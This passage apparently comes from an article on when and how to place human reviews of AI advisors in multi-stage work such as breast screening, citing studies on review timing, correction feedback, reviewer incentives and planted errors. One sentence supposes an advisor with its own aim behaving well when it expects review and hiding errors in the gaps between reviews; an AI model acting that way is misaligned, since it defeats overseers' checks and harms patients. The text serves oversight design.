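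Swapping two gaps illustrates the proof. Suppose a schedule has a gap of five stages followed by a gap of three. Swapping them leaves the total error the same, because the schedule still contains one gap of each length. But the review between them now happens two stages earlier, when there is less to read, so the schedule takes less work. The rule doesn't cover the stretch after the last review.

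Early reviews are therefore preferable only because reading takes more effort at later stages. If reviews took no effort, the best gaps between them would be equal or differ by one stage. If the effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start. For one intermediate set of values in a ten-stage task, the best times for three reviews are after stages 1, 4 and 9.

Luo and Ding tested five schedules on two ten-stage tasks: writing the related-work sections of 40 research papers and building ten web pages. Another AI model played the human reviewer, with access to the real section or a description of the page the client wanted. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10.

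| Reviews after stages | Writing: quality | Writing: length read (tokens) | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost (sum of stage numbers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Every review schedule did much better than no reviews. The support for the theorem is weaker, because only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 has a shrinking gap. For writing, that schedule produced nearly the same quality as the best schedule, though the reviewer had to read 60% more. For web pages, it did worse than three of the other schedules but better than reviewing the first three stages. Late reviews of web pages also cost more, because the researchers set the cost of each review equal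 to its stage number.

### Why a clinic may need a different schedule

Each stage of a clinic filters out patients, so later stages have less to review. In the example, reviewing everyone whom screening cleared takes 298 hours, while reviewing every treatment plan takes 22.5 hours. If later reviews take less time, the swapping argument works in reverse, and the gaps should never grow.

Filtering is also a reason to check early. In Luo and Ding's model, a late review can still repair early work because all of it is in the draft, but a doctor who reviews treatment plans never sees the woman with the score of 38. Since these two effects favor opposite choices, neither checking early nor checking late is a safe general rule for a clinic, and the hospital has to estimate the hours per error at each stage.

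A biased advisor could break the model's other assumptions. The AI in the model tries to do what the person wants but makes mistakes because it doesn't fully know what that is. Feedback therefore reduces its error, which grows again only as the AI moves on to new work. A bias from skewed training data could be just as strong immediately after a review as ten stages later. An advisor with its own aim might behave well when it expected a review and put its errors in the longer gaps between reviews, which is a reason to keep the timing random.

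The best spacing of checks also changes if the purpose is to find out which stage caused a bad result. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that a final outcome contains less information about a stage the more stages come after it. In one example, a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers made in 50 stages. If each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal, the tests can reveal problems up to about 47 stages back, so the factory needs at least one check along the way. At 90%, the limit is 72 stages, so the final test is enough.

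When every stage obscures evidence of earlier errors equally, evenly spaced checks make errors at the hardest-to-trace step as easy to trace as possible. When some stages obscure more than others, checks should be concentrated where the evidence is lost fastest. In breast screening, that might be at the all-clear letter, after which a woman with a missed tumour and a healthy woman look the same in the records.

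### What the reviewer says after finding an error

The worked example assumed that a reviewer who catches an error also fixes it. If the reviewer sends the case back to an AI system, whether the error gets fixed depends on the feedback. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 first errors in the audit of 300 replayed cases. The AI system continued from the same point in each case after a rejection with only an instruction to reconsider, or after a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reasons for it.

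| | Bare rejection | Reasoned correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original error resolved at the next decision point | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decision points | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The correction worked equally well as a structured form or as ordinary prose, so its content made the difference. Suppose treatment reviewers in the example of 10,000 people sent their objections to a system that responded at these rates. Each error fixed would take about 10 hours of reviewing with bare rejections and 3.4 hours with reasoned corrections, not counting the time to write them. Explaining an objection is therefore probably worth a few extra minutes.

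Some new problems were to be expected, since physicians rated about a quarter of all the decisions in the audit as potentially unsafe. But corrections led to more of them than rejections did, by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1), which is harder to explain. Faulty corrections were rarely the cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that some corrections became outdated, because the system may keep following advice after a new test result has made it wrong. In support of this, claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after corrections and 13% after rejections.

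In an experiment using replayed records, only 39.6% of the corrected cases recovered safely, meaning that the error was gone, the decision was defensible and no new unsafe problem appeared within two decision points. Part of the oversight budget should therefore go to rechecking corrected cases when new results come in. The feedback in the experiment went to AI systems rather than doctors. A doctor who changed the prescription would remove the original error, though doctors can also cling to outdated advice.

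### Why better advice makes checking harder

A 70% catch rate is least believable at the stages where errors are rarest. Someone who rereads every image that screening cleared will find a missed case about once every 21 hours of work, and few people can stay alert for that long without finding anything. As an advisor improves, errors become rarer at every stage, so a 70% catch rate becomes less believable at all of them.

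Reviewers also have less incentive to check an AI's work as it improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose careful checking catches every error but takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 per case, and the hospital pays a bonus for each correct final answer. A reviewer who approves everything still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking is worth the effort only if the bonus multiplied by the AI's error rate is at least $1. The bonus therefore has to be at least $10 per case if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%.

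Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if payment is based only on accuracy, the cost of getting reviewers to check carefully grows without limit as errors become rarer. Spot checks don't help, because a reviewer who approves everything will pass nearly all of them. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other doesn't help either. More elaborate payment rules may slow the growth in cost, but they don't cap it.

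One way to keep reviewers checking carefully is to plant known errors among the real cases and pay a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and each catch earns $20, a reviewer who catches them all earns an average of $1 per case, however good the AI becomes. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. In a hospital, the planted cases should come from old records, so that no patient receives the wrong treatment.

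The theory assumes that reviewers check only if doing so earns them more, but most hospitals don't pay doctors per correct answer. Professional duty may sustain some effort without a bonus, though Wharton argues in its summary that it isn't enough. Effort also depends on what reviewers believe about the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort, and therefore whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

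Planted errors can also measure d, the reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%, but only for errors like the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people corrected in the past. Neither easily reproduces a subtle bias, because a hospital has no archive of the errors it never noticed. If the planted errors are crude, a reviewer may learn to look for crude errors and score well. If the catch rate were 28%, as for the harder ordering errors in the Boston hospitals, the treatment review in the example would take 6.3 hours per error caught instead of 2.5.

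A second person who independently rereads all 135 treatment plans and catches 70% of what the first reviewer missed will find only 2.7 more errors in 22.5 hours, or one every 8.4 hours. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second reading would find even fewer. The hospital would do better to have the second reviewer reread the riskiest 5% of the cleared images.

A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the second reviewer catches 70% of its errors, and the hospital pays each reviewer a bonus based on the accuracy of their joint result. The first reviewer's effort then matters in only 0.3% of cases, so the bonus needed to make careful checking worthwhile rises from $100 to about $333. Giving each reviewer separate cases, with separate planted errors, avoids this problem.

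Wharton's summary points out that oversight takes fewer resources when an AI is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, since reviewers can concentrate on the tasks it does badly. A hospital might reasonably prefer an advisor with a known blind spot for dense breast tissue to a slightly more accurate one whose errors could be anywhere.

### Estimating the inputs in a real pipeline

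A hospital can get rough values for the formula in a few weeks, though some will remain uncertain.

1. Count the cases at each stage, including the people who leave the pipeline there. Time a reviewer on about 20 cases of each kind to estimate t.
2. Have reviewers judge a random sample from each pile without seeing the advice, then compare their answers with the decisions that doctors made. This gives p. Where errors are rare, sample more heavily near the threshold and weight the results accordingly.
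3. Mix old cases with planted errors into the reviewers' work, and make most of those errors plausible. Count an error towards d only if the reviewer catches it and the correction takes effect.
4. For errors made in the past, find out how many a later step caught in time. Don't rely on incident reports alone, because they make u look too small.
5. Ask clinicians how much harm each kind of error does if nobody corrects it. They will disagree, so record a range for L instead of a single number.
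6. Calculate the harm prevented per hour with both cautious and optimistic values. In the example, treatment review costs between 2.5 and 6.3 hours per error, depending on the catch rate, and the targeted rereading costs between 2.1 and 4.3, depending on the independent score. When ranges overlap like this, split the time between the two.
7. Keep some hours for random reviews at every stage, and repeat the estimates whenever the advisor's software or the mix of patients changes.
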